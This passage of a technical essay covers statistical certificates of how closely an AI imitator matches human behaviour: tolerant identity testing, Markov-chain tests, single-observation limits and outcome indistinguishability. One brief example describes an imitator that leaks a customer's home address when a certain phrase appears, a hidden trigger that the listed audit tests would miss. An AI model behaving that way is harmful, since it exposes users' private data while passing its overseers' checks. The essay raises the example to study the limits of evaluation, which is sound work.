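$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{K}{\log K}\cdot\max\left\{\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2},\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2}\Big)^2\right\}$$

samples. They measure distance by the sum of $|p_i-q_i|$, which is twice the total variation, but this changes only the constants. Their own tester comes within a factor of $\log K$ of the bound, provided that $\varepsilon_1$ is a small enough fraction of $\varepsilon_2$. It resembles the chi-squared test, except that it divides each reply's term by a factor that grows with the estimated gap $|p_i-q_i|$. A single large gap, like the one at the favourite reply, then counts in proportion to its size instead of its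 square.

Take $\varepsilon_1=0.05$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.1$. The plain test needs about $100/0.01=10{,}000$ choices. For the tolerant test, $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2^2$ is 5 and $K/\ln K$ is 1,086, so the second term is $1{,}086\times25$, or about 27,000. Learning the whole distribution, by estimating every $p_i$ from its frequency, takes about $K/\varepsilon_2^2$, or a million. The gaps widen for longer lists of replies:

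| Possible replies | Plain test | Tolerant test | Learning the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 10 thousand | 27 thousand | 1 million |
| 1 million | 100 thousand | 1.8 million | 100 million |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 900 billion | 100 trillion |

All these figures omit constant factors, which could easily change any of them severalfold. The tolerant column gives the second term of the lower bound. When $\varepsilon_1$ is half of $\varepsilon_2$, as here, known methods match it up to a constant.

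A certifier usually has a log of fixed size and wants to know how small a distance it can detect. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) restates the bound in these terms. Ignoring logarithms, the plain test detects a distance of about $K^{1/4}/\sqrt N$, while a properly tolerant test needs a gap of about $\sqrt{K/N}$ between the distances it accepts and those it rejects. For a million logged choices among 10,000 possible replies, the detectable distance is about 0.01 and the required gap is about 0.1.

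Canonne and colleagues show that the tolerance $\varepsilon_1$ can be as large as the smaller of $1/\sqrt K$ and $\varepsilon_2/K^{1/4}$ before the sample size has to grow, again up to constants. In the example both are 0.01, ten times the tolerance that earlier analyses gave. Their tester also doesn't need $\varepsilon_1$ as an input, and with a larger log the same procedure accepts more distant copies.

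### Where the logarithm comes from

Two human policies show why tolerance requires so many samples. Policy A gives half of the replies a probability of $1.2/K$ each and the other half $0.8/K$ each. Its total variation distance from a uniform imitator is 0.1. Policy B gives three quarters of the replies $1/K$ each, one eighth $1.4/K$ each and one eighth $0.6/K$ each, and its distance is 0.05. The certifier doesn't know beforehand which replies belong to which group.

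A tolerant test has to reject A and accept B. But A and B have the same sum of $p_i^2$ and the same sum of $p_i^3$, so they produce the same expected number of matching pairs and of matching triples. They first differ in matching groups of four. In 10,000 choices we expect 517 such groups under A and 519 under B, with random variation of more than 20.

The lower bound extends this construction. Canonne and colleagues build close and far policies that agree on many moments, which are averages of powers of $p_i$. When $N$ is not much larger than $K$, hardly any reply appears more than about $\log K$ times, so the logged data contain almost no information about higher moments. Tests that reach the optimal rate use roughly $\log K$ moments to approximate the sum of $|p_i-q_i|$, which is hard because low-degree polynomials fit the absolute value's kink at zero badly. These tests need fewer samples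 than learning the distribution does, by a factor of $\log K$, and the lower bound shows that no method can achieve a larger reduction.

### A certificate anyone can compute

For moderate $K$, the certifier can skip the tests and use the observed frequencies directly:

$$U=\frac12\sum_i\left|\frac{N_i}{N}-q_i\right|+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

This is valid for every human policy because sampling noise can only raise the first term on average, and the term rarely falls far below its average, since changing one human choice moves it by at most $1/N$. The noise also makes $U$ pessimistic. For a perfect copy of a human who chooses uniformly among 10,000 replies, $U$ at 95% confidence is about 0.38 with 10,000 choices, 0.13 with 100,000 and 0.041 with a million.

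High confidence requires little extra data here. With a million choices, going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence raises the last term from 0.0012 to 0.0026. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a tolerant test. Its sample size is proportional to $K+\log(1/\delta)$, so with $K$ = 10,000 replies, 99.9999% confidence adds only about 14 to the 10,000. Repeating a weaker test and taking a majority vote would instead multiply the sample size.

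The number of replies on the list can also overstate the difficulty. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) shows that if nearly all the probability lies on $s$ outcomes, about $s$ samples are enough to learn the distribution to a fixed accuracy, even when nobody knows $s$ or the outcomes in advance. If 50 of the 10,000 replies account for 99% of agents' choices, learning the distribution of those choices to within 0.1 takes on the order of 5,000 samples instead of a million. Canonne and colleagues similarly replace $K$ with quantities computed from the known distribution after removing its rarest outcomes, so the certifier can tell from the imitator alone whether the problem is easy.

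### Which distances samples can test

Everything so far has used total variation. Daskalakis and colleagues work out the cost for other distances too, and they let a test use one distance for acceptance and another for rejection. With the definitions from the first section and the human first in KL and chi-squared, their results for a known imitator are:

| Must accept when | Must reject when | Samples needed |
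|---|---|---|
| the policies are equal, or chi-squared is at most $\varepsilon^2/4$ | total variation is at least $\varepsilon$, or squared Hellinger at least $\varepsilon^2$ | about $\sqrt K/\varepsilon^2$ |
| KL, Hellinger or total variation is small | total variation or Hellinger exceeds a larger fixed threshold | about $K/\log K$ |
| the policies are equal | KL or chi-squared is at least $\varepsilon^2$ | no finite number |

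The impossibility result for KL needs only two actions. The KL is infinite if the imitator never pulls out at the junction and people sometimes do (see the first section). But if people pull out with probability $\eta$, distinguishing them from people who always wait takes about $1/\eta$ observations, and $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of observations is always enough.

This example depends on the imitator giving some action zero probability. Daskalakis and colleagues note that about $\sqrt K$ samples are enough to detect a large KL when the imitator is uniform. A developer could therefore make KL testable by mixing 1% of uniformly random replies into the imitator, so that no probability falls below $0.01/K$. But the deployed imitator would then give a random reply 1% of the time, which seems a large drawback to accept for a better certificate. The same fix isn't available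 for the imitator-first KL, because the zeros that matter there are in the human policy, which the certifier can't change.

A test can accept policies with a small KL, but it needs many samples. For a uniform imitator, the KL equals $\ln K$ minus the human's entropy, so the test has to recognise high entropy. This was infeasible for the long episodes in the previous section, but with a fixed list of $K$ replies it takes nearly $K$ samples.

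Making the test tolerate a small chi-squared distance requires no extra samples, which is probably the most useful result for a developer. Suppose the human's probability for every reply is within 5% of the imitator's. The chi-squared distance is then at most $0.05^2=0.0025$, the largest distance the test must accept at $\varepsilon=0.1$. So an imitator with small relative errors everywhere passes. For the human with a favourite reply, the KL is 0.037 and the total variation is 0.01, but the chi-squared distance is about 1 because the human uses that reply 100 times as often as the imitator predicts. An imitator that badly underestimates a few common replies may therefore fail a test with this few samples, even though its total variation is small.

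Hellinger distance is the better choice for rejection. If people never take some act and the imitator takes it with probability $b$, the squared Hellinger distance is at least $b$. A test at $\varepsilon=0.1$ rejects when the squared Hellinger distance reaches 0.01, so, at the stated confidence, an imitator that passes takes such acts at most 1% of the time. This test requires about 10,000 samples. With total variation, the same 1% limit requires a test at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and about a million samples.

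Testing in Hellinger distance also takes fewer samples when errors accumulate. If the same situation comes up 100 times in an episode, independently each time, the squared Hellinger distance for the episode is at most 100 times the value for one occurrence. Testing each occurrence at a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 is therefore enough to keep the episode's total variation below 0.1, and takes about a million samples. Adding up total variation instead would require a threshold of 0.001 per occurrence and about 100 million samples.

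These results all rely on knowing the imitator's probabilities. If a company only lets outsiders sample from its model, they have to compare two unknown distributions, and Daskalakis and colleagues show that even chi-squared tolerance then requires at least about $K/\log K$ samples in total. An outsider can compensate by drawing a very large number of samples from the model, which takes no human work.

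### Whole episodes as strings

An episode is a string of actions, so if we ignore the environment's own randomness, we can treat each complete string as one of $K$ responses. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025) do this for strings of unlimited length in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*. They assume the known distribution comes from a finite-state machine with non-negative weights, which makes long strings exponentially rare. They use a description of the machine to compute a length $\theta$ such that longer strings have a total probability below $\varepsilon/3$, then apply Canonne and colleagues' test to the strings up to that length. In certification the known distribution is the imitator's, so the finite-state assumption is about the model and the certifier may be able to check it.

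Their theorem states that the test accepts whenever the distance is below $\varepsilon$ and rejects whenever it is $\varepsilon$ or more. No test can guarantee this, because no finite sample can separate distances just below $\varepsilon$ from distances just above it. The algorithm's steps support a weaker guarantee, roughly acceptance up to $\varepsilon/3$ and rejection beyond $5\varepsilon/3$, as long as the certifier also checks how often people produce strings longer than $\theta$.

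The larger problem is the number of strings. Two actions and episodes of up to 20 steps give about two million strings, and the plain test at $\varepsilon=0.1$ then needs around 145,000 episodes. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and replies of up to ten words give about $10^{47}$ strings, and even the square root of that number is about $3\times10^{23}$.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, try to make this test applicable to language models. They take a transformer (the neural network design behind most language models) with a single layer and rewrite its attention mechanism as a network that keeps running totals. They then tabulate its output on every combination of a beginning and an ending up to length $\theta$. Factoring the table yields a finite-state machine with weighted transitions, which reproduces the model exactly if the table has low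 rank and approximately otherwise. The table grows exponentially with $\theta$, and they have not run the method on real transformers. Their identity theorem again has no gap between acceptance and rejection.

Even a working conversion would help little in certifying fidelity. The certifier can already compute the imitator's probability for any string, and can find a suitable $\theta$ by sampling from the imitator. But they lack human episodes, and the number needed still grows exponentially with length.

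One way to reduce that number is to use a weaker distance. Total variation covers every possible event, including ones that no practical procedure could recognise. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) counts only differences that a function from a limited class can detect, such as a decision tree with a given number of leaves. Suppose that decision trees with $s$ leaves can describe both the known distribution over strings of $n$ bits and the unknown one, which here is the human's. Then the test works even for total variation and needs $n^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ samples. For fixed $s$ and $\varepsilon$ that is polynomial in $n$, whereas the general test needs about $2^{n/2}$. Without the assumption about the human's distribution, the certifier would get a guarantee only in the weaker distance.

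### One long recording

Long behaviour also becomes manageable if the same states recur. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its current state. A single long recording of a chain with $K$ states contains many visits to each state, although successive observations are not independent.

*Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (2019) reduces this problem to the one at the start of the section. Once every state has appeared often enough in the recording, the test applies an ordinary identity test to the transitions out of each state and accepts if all pass. With 100 states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each state needs about $\sqrt{100}/0.01=1{,}000$ visits, compared with 10,000 for learning its transitions. The rarest state determines how long the recording must be. If the chain is in that state one step in 100,000, 1,000 visits take about 100 million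 steps. The recording also has to be long compared with the chain's mixing time, which is the number of steps before its state barely depends on where it started.

Other tests avoid waiting for rare states by giving them less weight. *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) measures how quickly recordings of two chains become distinguishable as they get longer, so a difference in a rarely visited state counts for little. Its test needs about $K/\varepsilon$ steps plus a term for the time the chain takes to reach its states. *Testing Markov Chains without Hitting* (2019) removes that term by testing groups of states that are well connected to each other but have few connections to the rest. *A Geometric Reduction Approach for Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (2023) gives the number of steps this requires as about $K/\varepsilon^4$.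 For 10,000 states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first formula gives 100,000 steps before the extra term, and the second gives 100 million.

Both results assume symmetry, meaning that the chain moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with the same probability as from $j$ to $i$. Human behaviour is rarely symmetric. For example, a driver who sees a child brakes within a second but takes much longer to get back up to speed. *A Geometric Reduction Approach* handles reversible chains, which look statistically the same when played backwards, by converting them into symmetric chains with more states. Reversibility is a weaker condition than symmetry, but the driver's braking and accelerating violate it too. *Identity testing of reversible Markov chains* (2021) describes the sample size for Markov chains in general as far from settled.

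These Markov tests also distinguish identical chains from distant ones, so they are not guaranteed to accept a near copy. They require a short list of states, each containing everything relevant to the person's next action. A driver's state might have to include the last few seconds of traffic, and a support agent's the whole conversation so far. The more history a state includes, the less often it recurs, and a state that includes the entire history occurs only once.

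## Theorems on sample size when each situation occurs once

When every situation includes its whole history, the log records only one person's choice in each situation, so it has no repeated choices for the tests in the previous section to use.

### Chance and fixed habits leave the same log

Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, give an example in which every situation calls for a yes or a no. In one world, people say yes with probability 1/2 in every situation. In the other, a fair coin flip fixed the answer to each situation beforehand, and people always give that answer. If each situation appears once, both worlds produce a patternless string with about as many yeses as noes, and no calculation on the log can tell them apart.

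An imitator that says yes half the time in every situation is a perfect copy of people in the first world, but its total variation distance from them is 0.5 in every situation in the second. As with the hidden scripts, a valid certificate at 95% confidence must therefore return at least 0.5 on 95% of logs from either world, even when the imitator is a perfect copy.

Which world we are in can matter a lot. For example, if people approve a refund exactly when the customer is entitled to one, the imitator gives refunds to half of the customers who aren't entitled to them.

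In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) raise the same problem for predictions about individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. Each patient's five years happen only once. They point out that outcomes alone can't show whether patients' chances of survival lie between 0 and 1 or every case is settled in advance.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring more than one human answer per scenario. When data are scarcer, they suggest either pooling similar scenarios, which gives a result about groups instead of single scenarios, or assuming a model that links scenarios, which makes the result depend on the model.

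### A certificate from single observations

The example doesn't rule out every useful certificate. In each logged situation, let the imitator draw its own action and see whether it differs from the human's. In a situation $h$, this happens with probability

$$1-\sum_a p(a\mid h)\,q(a\mid h)\;\ge\;1-\sum_a\min\{p(a\mid h),q(a\mid h)\},$$

because the product of two probabilities is never larger than either of them. The right-hand side is the total variation distance at $h$. So the mismatch rate is an upper limit on the distance, averaged over the situations that people reach. The certifier doesn't even need to draw the actions. If $a_i$ is the human's action in situation $h_i$, and we take one decision from each episode to keep the observations independent, then

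$$U=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(1-q(a_i\mid h_i)\big)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

is a valid certificate for every human policy.

At the junction from the first section, people pull out 1% of the time and the imitator 5%. The mismatch rate is 0.059 and the true distance is 0.04, so the certificate is fairly tight. A perfect copy would have a mismatch rate of 0.0198. If situations never repeat, no valid certificate can reliably certify a distance below 0.0198 for such a copy, because the people might be following fixed habits, always pulling out at 1% of junctions and never at the others.

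The certificate is therefore useful where people are predictable, but much less so for conversation. If the imitator gives the human's next word a probability of 0.4 on average, the limit on total variation is 0.6 per word, even if nobody could predict the words better. The certificate also covers only single decisions, because adding up total variation over a long episode soon gives a useless limit, as in the first section.

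### Intervals that never shrink

An average over situations may hide large errors in a few of them, so a certifier might prefer to know the human's probability in the particular situation at hand. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, shows how little a log can prove about this. The theorem has these conditions:

- The log consists of $N$ independent pairs, each with a situation and a yes/no action, all from the same distribution.
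- For a new situation from that distribution, the certifier reports an interval for the human's probability of saying yes. The interval must contain the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the distribution is. This probability is an average over logs and new situations, so the interval may fail badly in a few situations.
- The bound on length applies to every distribution in which no single situation has positive probability, so that no situation ever repeats.

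Barber first proves that any such interval must also contain the human's next action, coded as 0 or 1, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. An interval that has to reach 0 or 1 most of the time will be wide when people are unpredictable. If people say yes with the same probability $t\le 1/2$ in every situation, and $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the average length is at least

$$\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{\alpha}{2t} & \text{if } t>\alpha,\\[2mm] \dfrac{t}{2\alpha} & \text{if } t\le\alpha.\end{cases}$$

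$N$ does not appear in this formula. At 95% confidence, the average length is at least 0.95 for people who say yes half the time and at least 0.75 for people who say yes 10% of the time. For people who pull out at 1% of junctions, it is at least 0.1, which is ten times the probability the certifier wants to know.

We can derive the value of 0.95 with another pair of worlds. In one, people say yes with probability 1/2 everywhere. In the other, there are $S$ situations, and each has its own probability of a yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A situation that appears once gets a yes half the time in either world. The logs differ only if a situation repeats, which has a probability of at most about $N^2/S$, and we can make $S$ as large as we like. In the second world, the interval for a new situation has to contain that situation's probability of a yes 95% of the time. The log contains no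 information about this probability, which is uniformly random, so the chance that an interval contains it equals the interval's length. The average length therefore has to be at least 0.95, and it must be the same in the first world.

Barber also constructs an interval that comes close to the minimum length when a regression method can learn the human's probabilities from the log. Even a certifier who has learned them almost perfectly can't report an interval shorter than the minimum without an assumption, such as that similar situations have similar probabilities. The next section discusses how much such assumptions help.

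The result also extends beyond yes/no actions. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) reports that Medarametla and Candès proved the same for the median of a numerical response, such as how far drivers turn the wheel.

### What a few repeats add

A computer can store only finitely many different situations, so strictly speaking every digital log comes from a distribution in which repeats are possible. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on assumption-free statistics, intervals can shrink when situations come from a discrete set, but not when every situation has probability zero. Lee and Barber (2021) analyse the cases in between in *Distribution-free inference for regression*.

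They measure the variety of situations by the effective support size $M$, the smallest number of situations that together account for nearly all of the probability. If $N$ is well below $\sqrt M$, the log probably contains no repeats and Barber's conclusion holds. Once $N$ exceeds $\sqrt M$, intervals can shrink, and the best possible length is proportional to

$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{N^{1/2}}.$$

To reach this length, the certifier needs a good guess of the human's probabilities. Lee and Barber suggest fitting one on a separate part of the data. For certification, the frozen imitator can serve as the guess, since its developer trained it on other records of the same people. The interval is then centred on the imitator's probability $q$, and it remains valid even if the imitator is bad, though it is longer.

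The method works by checking the guess on repeated situations. Suppose a situation occurs twice, with human actions $y_1$ and $y_2$ coded as 0 or 1. Lee and Barber's statistic for that situation simplifies to

$$(y_1-q)(y_2-q),$$

which on average equals $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ is the human's probability of a yes. With $q=1/2$, people with fixed habits give the same answer both times, so the product is always 1/4. For people who choose at random, it is 1/4 or −1/4 equally often and averages zero. One observation per situation can't separate these two groups, but a few dozen pairs can.

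If situations are described by 40 yes/no facts and all combinations are equally likely, then $M$ is about $10^{12}$ and the threshold is $10^6$ episodes, at which we expect about half a repeated pair. With $10^8$ episodes we expect 5,000 pairs, and the formula gives an interval length of $1{,}000/10{,}000=0.1$. The log then contains fewer than one in 10,000 of the possible situations, so the interval applies mostly to situations that are not in the log. It can apply to them because the repeated situations are a random sample and the guarantee is an average over situations.

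That length omits constant factors, which are large here. Putting these values into Lee and Barber's formula at 90% confidence gives an interval from 0 to 1, even if the imitator is perfect. For a perfect imitator of people who choose at random, the interval excludes nothing until about 50 billion episodes, and it takes more than a trillion to bring both ends within 0.1 of the true value. Their lower bound on interval length rules out only lengths below about 0.003 at $10^8$ episodes. The best achievable length is somewhere between that bound and the length their formula gives, and Lee and Barber leave a practical method to future work.

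A certifier who wants only the average distance can get a tighter bound from the same pairs. One step in Lee and Barber's proof bounds the average gap between the guess and the human's probabilities. For a yes/no action, this gap is the total variation distance. With $10^{12}$ situations and a perfect imitator, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.78 with $10^8$ episodes, 0.23 with $10^9$ and 0.07 with $10^{10}$. For people who choose at random, the last two bounds are lower than the mismatch certificate, which can't go below 0.5.

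Forty yes/no facts is a short description of a situation, and the threshold doubles with every two facts added, reaching about $10^{15}$ episodes at 100 facts. Some combinations of facts are so rare in practice that the effective number of situations may be much smaller than the number of combinations. Lee and Barber show that their lower bound stays the same even if the certifier knows exactly how often each situation arises, so a certifier can't make up for missing human answers by collecting more situations.

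### Agreement on a list of tests

Most logs of long behaviour are well below the threshold, so the certifier can only prove weaker claims. One is that people and the imitator agree, on average over situations, on every test in a fixed list. A test is a yes/no question about a situation and the action taken in it, such as "was this a complaint, and did the reply contain an apology?" The certifier counts how often the answer is yes for the logged human actions, then uses the imitator's probabilities, or many samples from it, to work out how often it would be yes if the imitator had acted in the same situations.

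To find the required sample size, we hold the $N$ logged situations fixed, again with one decision per episode. For a single test, each human action contributes a 0 or a 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed frequency is more than $\varepsilon$ from its expected value is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. With $F$ tests, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most $F$ times as large. We want this to be no more than $\delta$, which gives

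$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2F/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a million tests, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is 17.5 and $N$ is about 87,500. The number of tests has little effect on the result:

| Tests in the list | Episodes needed ($\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 |
| 1,000 | 53,000 |
| 1 million | 87,500 |
| 1 trillion | 157,000 |

If the largest gap on any of the million tests is 0.004 in the log, the certifier can state with 95% confidence that every true gap, averaged over the logged situations, is at most 0.014. Extending this bound to future situations from the same source takes at most four times as many episodes, or 350,000, because the sample of situations is then random too. The certifier has to write the list of tests before looking at the log, because otherwise they could choose tests that the imitator happens to pass.

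The formula does not depend on the length of the episodes or the number of possible situations. About 3.5 million episodes would cover every test that can be written as a computer program of up to 1,000 bits. However, nobody could run all $2^{1000}$ of them, so computing time is the limit for very large lists of tests.

Statisticians call the largest gap over a set of tests an integral probability metric. If the set contains every possible yes/no test, this metric equals the total variation distance. For yes/no actions, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, cite the corresponding fact that the largest gap never exceeds the average absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities. The two are equal when the set includes every test. With $M$ situations and two actions there are $2^{2M}$ possible tests,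 and the formula then gives about $0.7M/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the familiar sample size for learning a whole distribution. For $M=10^{12}$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is $7\times10^{15}$ episodes.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork and colleagues build a general theory around this kind of agreement. A predictor gives each individual a probability of some outcome. It satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests if every test $A$ in the class gives a yes about equally often on real and simulated outcomes:

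$$\big|\Pr[A(h,a_{\text{real}})=1]-\Pr[A(h,a_{\text{simulated}})=1]\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $h$ is the individual, or for our purposes the situation, and the imitator generates the simulated action.

The theory has four levels, which differ in how much the tests may use besides the situation and the outcome. Dwork and colleagues illustrate them with a medical board that audits a survival predictor. The board sees only patients' files and outcomes at the first level, and also sees the prediction for each patient at the second. It may query the predictor about patients who aren't in the files at the third level, and read the code at the fourth. With access to the predictions, the board can check calibration within groups, for example whether 30% of the elderly patients given a 30% chance of survival do survive. Someone certifying a frozen imitator usually has all four kinds of access,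 so they can include such tests in the list.

At the first two levels of access, Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor of size proportional to $s/\varepsilon^2$ can pass every test of size $s$, measured in logic gates, however complicated reality is. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 10,000 times the size of the largest test, up to a constant. At the two higher levels, they show, under plausible assumptions, that the predictor may have to be far larger. They conclude that auditors should be able to query a model rather than having to rely on its past predictions.

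Training an imitator to pass a list of tests may take far more data than checking whether it passes them. Hu and colleagues quote an upper bound for learning that grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for checking. They also replace the logarithm of the number of tests with a complexity measure that can be finite for infinite classes of tests.

Ordinary training may help a model pass such tests. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that approximately minimising a language model's log-loss makes its next $k$ words indistinguishable from the training text to any recurrent neural network of limited size. Suppose a test in this class detects whether a continuation breaks some rule, and human text never breaks it. A model that satisfies the guarantee then breaks the rule in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its continuations. This result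 concerns a training objective, so a certifier with a frozen model would still need to check that the model satisfies the guarantee.

### What a passed list leaves open

An imitator can pass every test on the list and still do something that none of them detects. Suppose it reveals a customer's home address whenever a message contains a certain phrase. A million tests of tone, length and refund decisions wouldn't detect this. A test for leaked addresses would, but only if someone thought to include it.

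Adding every test that a computer could run in reasonable time still wouldn't be enough. Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which half of all individuals certainly have the outcome and half don't, but no efficient procedure can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that says 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test, although it is off by 1/2 for each individual. The same could happen if people approve a payment exactly when it carries a valid authentication code, which they check with a secret key, and half of the requests are forged. An imitator without the key that approves every request with probability 1/2 would approve half of the forgeries, but a tester who also lacks the key couldn't distinguish its decisions from the human ones. Dwork and colleagues regard 1/2 as the best prediction available to anyone with limited computing power. This is a good reason for a forecaster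 to predict 1/2, but it doesn't justify letting an imitator approve payments with that probability.

An imitator can have a small overall error and still make serious mistakes in rare situations. Hu and colleagues describe a self-driving car's image classifier with a 1% error rate, all of whose errors could fall on important obstructions. They argue for choosing tests that target the serious mistakes, and they would sometimes prefer a model with a larger overall error if it does better on those tests. The certifier has to set up such tests carefully. If only 1% of situations contain a large obstruction, the result of a test for "there is an obstruction and the car brakes" can differ by at most 0.01 between people and the imitator, even if people always brake and the imitator never does, so the test is worthless when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

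Calculating the frequency only among situations with an obstruction solves this problem. For a million tests of this kind, about 875 logged obstructions are enough to measure each frequency to within 0.1, and a log of 87,500 episodes contains about that many. The original test would need $\varepsilon=0.001$ and nearly nine million episodes to reach the same precision.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half of all refund requests concern faulty goods and half concern changes of mind. People always refund the first kind and never the second, while the imitator refunds each request with probability 1/2. Both grant half of all requests, so a test that only counts refunds finds no difference. Splitting the requests into the two kinds exposes the imitator at once. But it may make the same mistake again within each kind, for instance by ignoring the date of purchase, and each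 further split leaves fewer cases per group. With 100,000 logged requests and one yes/no frequency per group, the precision at 95% confidence falls quickly:

| Groups of equal size | Requests per group | Precision of every group's frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | ±0.017 |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±0.064 |
| 1,000 | 100 | ±0.23 |
| 10,000 | 10 | ±0.80 |

Lee and Barber suggest that their use of repeats could extend to groups, even when there are more groups than log entries. The guarantee would hold on average over the groups, so it could fail for any particular group.

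## Guarantees that assume something about the human policy

The certifier has to assume something about the human policy $p$ to rule out the human with hidden scripts and the people with fixed habits. The usual assumption is realizability, which means that $p$ belongs to a known class $\Pi$. For refund requests, $\Pi$ might contain every policy that bases its decision on ten listed facts about the request.

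### Replacing the unknown entropy

No model has a lower long-run log-loss than the human policy, so if that policy is in $\Pi$, the lowest loss in the class is the human's entropy, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q(x)]-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_p[-\log \pi(x)].$$

So the class supplies the lower limit on entropy that samples alone can't provide. In practice, the certifier compares the imitator with whichever policy in the class best fits $N$ held-out episodes:

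$$G=\frac1N\Big(\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^N\log\pi(x_i)-\sum_{i=1}^N\log q(x_i)\Big).$$

The best-fitting policy fits the logged episodes at least as well as the human policy does, so $G$ is at least the average of $\log\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$ over those episodes. The expected value of that average is the KL divergence.

$G$ can still be smaller than the KL, because the log may lack rare episodes where $p/q$ is enormous. To certify the KL itself, the certifier also has to assume a limit on this ratio. Squared Hellinger distance doesn't need one. For an imitator whose training did not use these $N$ episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

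$$D_H^2\;\le\;G+\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The proof starts with the average of $\sqrt{q(x)/p(x)}$ over human episodes, which is $\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)q(x)} = 1-D_H^2/2$. The product of these square roots over $N$ independent episodes therefore averages at most $e^{-ND_H^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds $e^{-ND_H^2/2}/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound with the average log ratio in place of $G$. The bound also holds for $G$, because $G$ is at least as large as the average log ratio.

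This certificate can be small even when human entropy is high. With a class of 1,000 policies, 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, a perfect copy of the human gets a certificate of at most 0.0016 on at least 95% of logs. Without the assumption, every valid certificate for KL had to be at least 968 nats because of the hidden scripts.

The class can't be too rich, though. If $\Pi$ contains every setting of a large neural network, some setting may memorise the held-out episodes and have a loss close to zero. $G$ is then nearly the imitator's whole log-loss, which is the useless limit we started with. The certifier also has to find the best-fitting policy in $\Pi$, or at least a limit on how well it fits. Ordinary training finds a good setting but not provably the best one, and a search that stops early makes $G$ too small.

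### When the class leaves the human out

If the closest policy in $\Pi$ has KL divergence $c$ from the human policy, the lowest loss in the class is the human entropy plus $c$. The imitator's excess loss over that minimum is then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-c$, which understates the imitator's divergence from the human policy by $c$.

Suppose people pull out exactly when there is a gap in the traffic, which is 1% of the time, and $\Pi$ contains only policies that pull out at a fixed rate regardless of traffic. The best policy in $\Pi$ has a rate of 1% and a log-loss of 0.056 nats, although the human entropy is zero. An imitator with the same rate has no excess loss over that policy, so with enough data its certificate is close to zero, even though there is no gap 99% of the times it pulls out.

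Adding policies that look at the traffic would expose it. Extending the class can only raise $G$, so the certificate becomes safer but larger. If a wider class predicts fresh episodes better, the old class was too small. The certifier can't tell from the log that a class is large enough, because the hidden-scripts human produces the same kind of log as an ordinary human.

A weaker assumption is that some policy in the class is close to the human. Suppose its chi-squared distance from the human, with the human first and over whole episodes, is at most $\varepsilon$. The same method of proof then gives

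$$D_H^2\;\le\;G+\ln(1+\varepsilon)+\frac{3\ln(2/\delta)}{N}.$$

For the people who watch for gaps, the chi-squared distance to the best traffic-blind policy is 1, so the correction adds 0.69, while the true squared Hellinger distance is only 0.028. The corrected certificate is valid but too loose to be useful, and the certifier would need to know $\varepsilon$ beforehand.

Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for training. If the class contains a policy within chi-squared distance $\varepsilon$ of a human who always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy they train falls short of the human's total reward by an amount that grows with $\varepsilon$ but not with episode length. If the certifier knows only that some policy in the class has a low error rate at a typical step, the guarantee for the basic method of minimising the number of mistakes multiplies that rate by the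 number of steps. They note that this factor is unavoidable in general.

The experiments use a neural network as the expert and make realizability hold by giving the imitator the same architecture, which nobody can do when the expert is a person.

### Why episode length drops out

The training guarantee in the first section also follows from the inequality for $D_H^2$, applied to every policy in $\Pi$ at once with an error probability of $\delta/|\Pi|$ for each. Training picks the policy that gives the log the highest probability, so the average of $\log\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$ for this policy is at most zero, and the inequality reduces to $D_H^2\le 2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$.

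The argument does not depend on the number of steps. Each episode counts as one draw from a distribution, whether it has 10 steps or 10,000, and the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio $p/q$.

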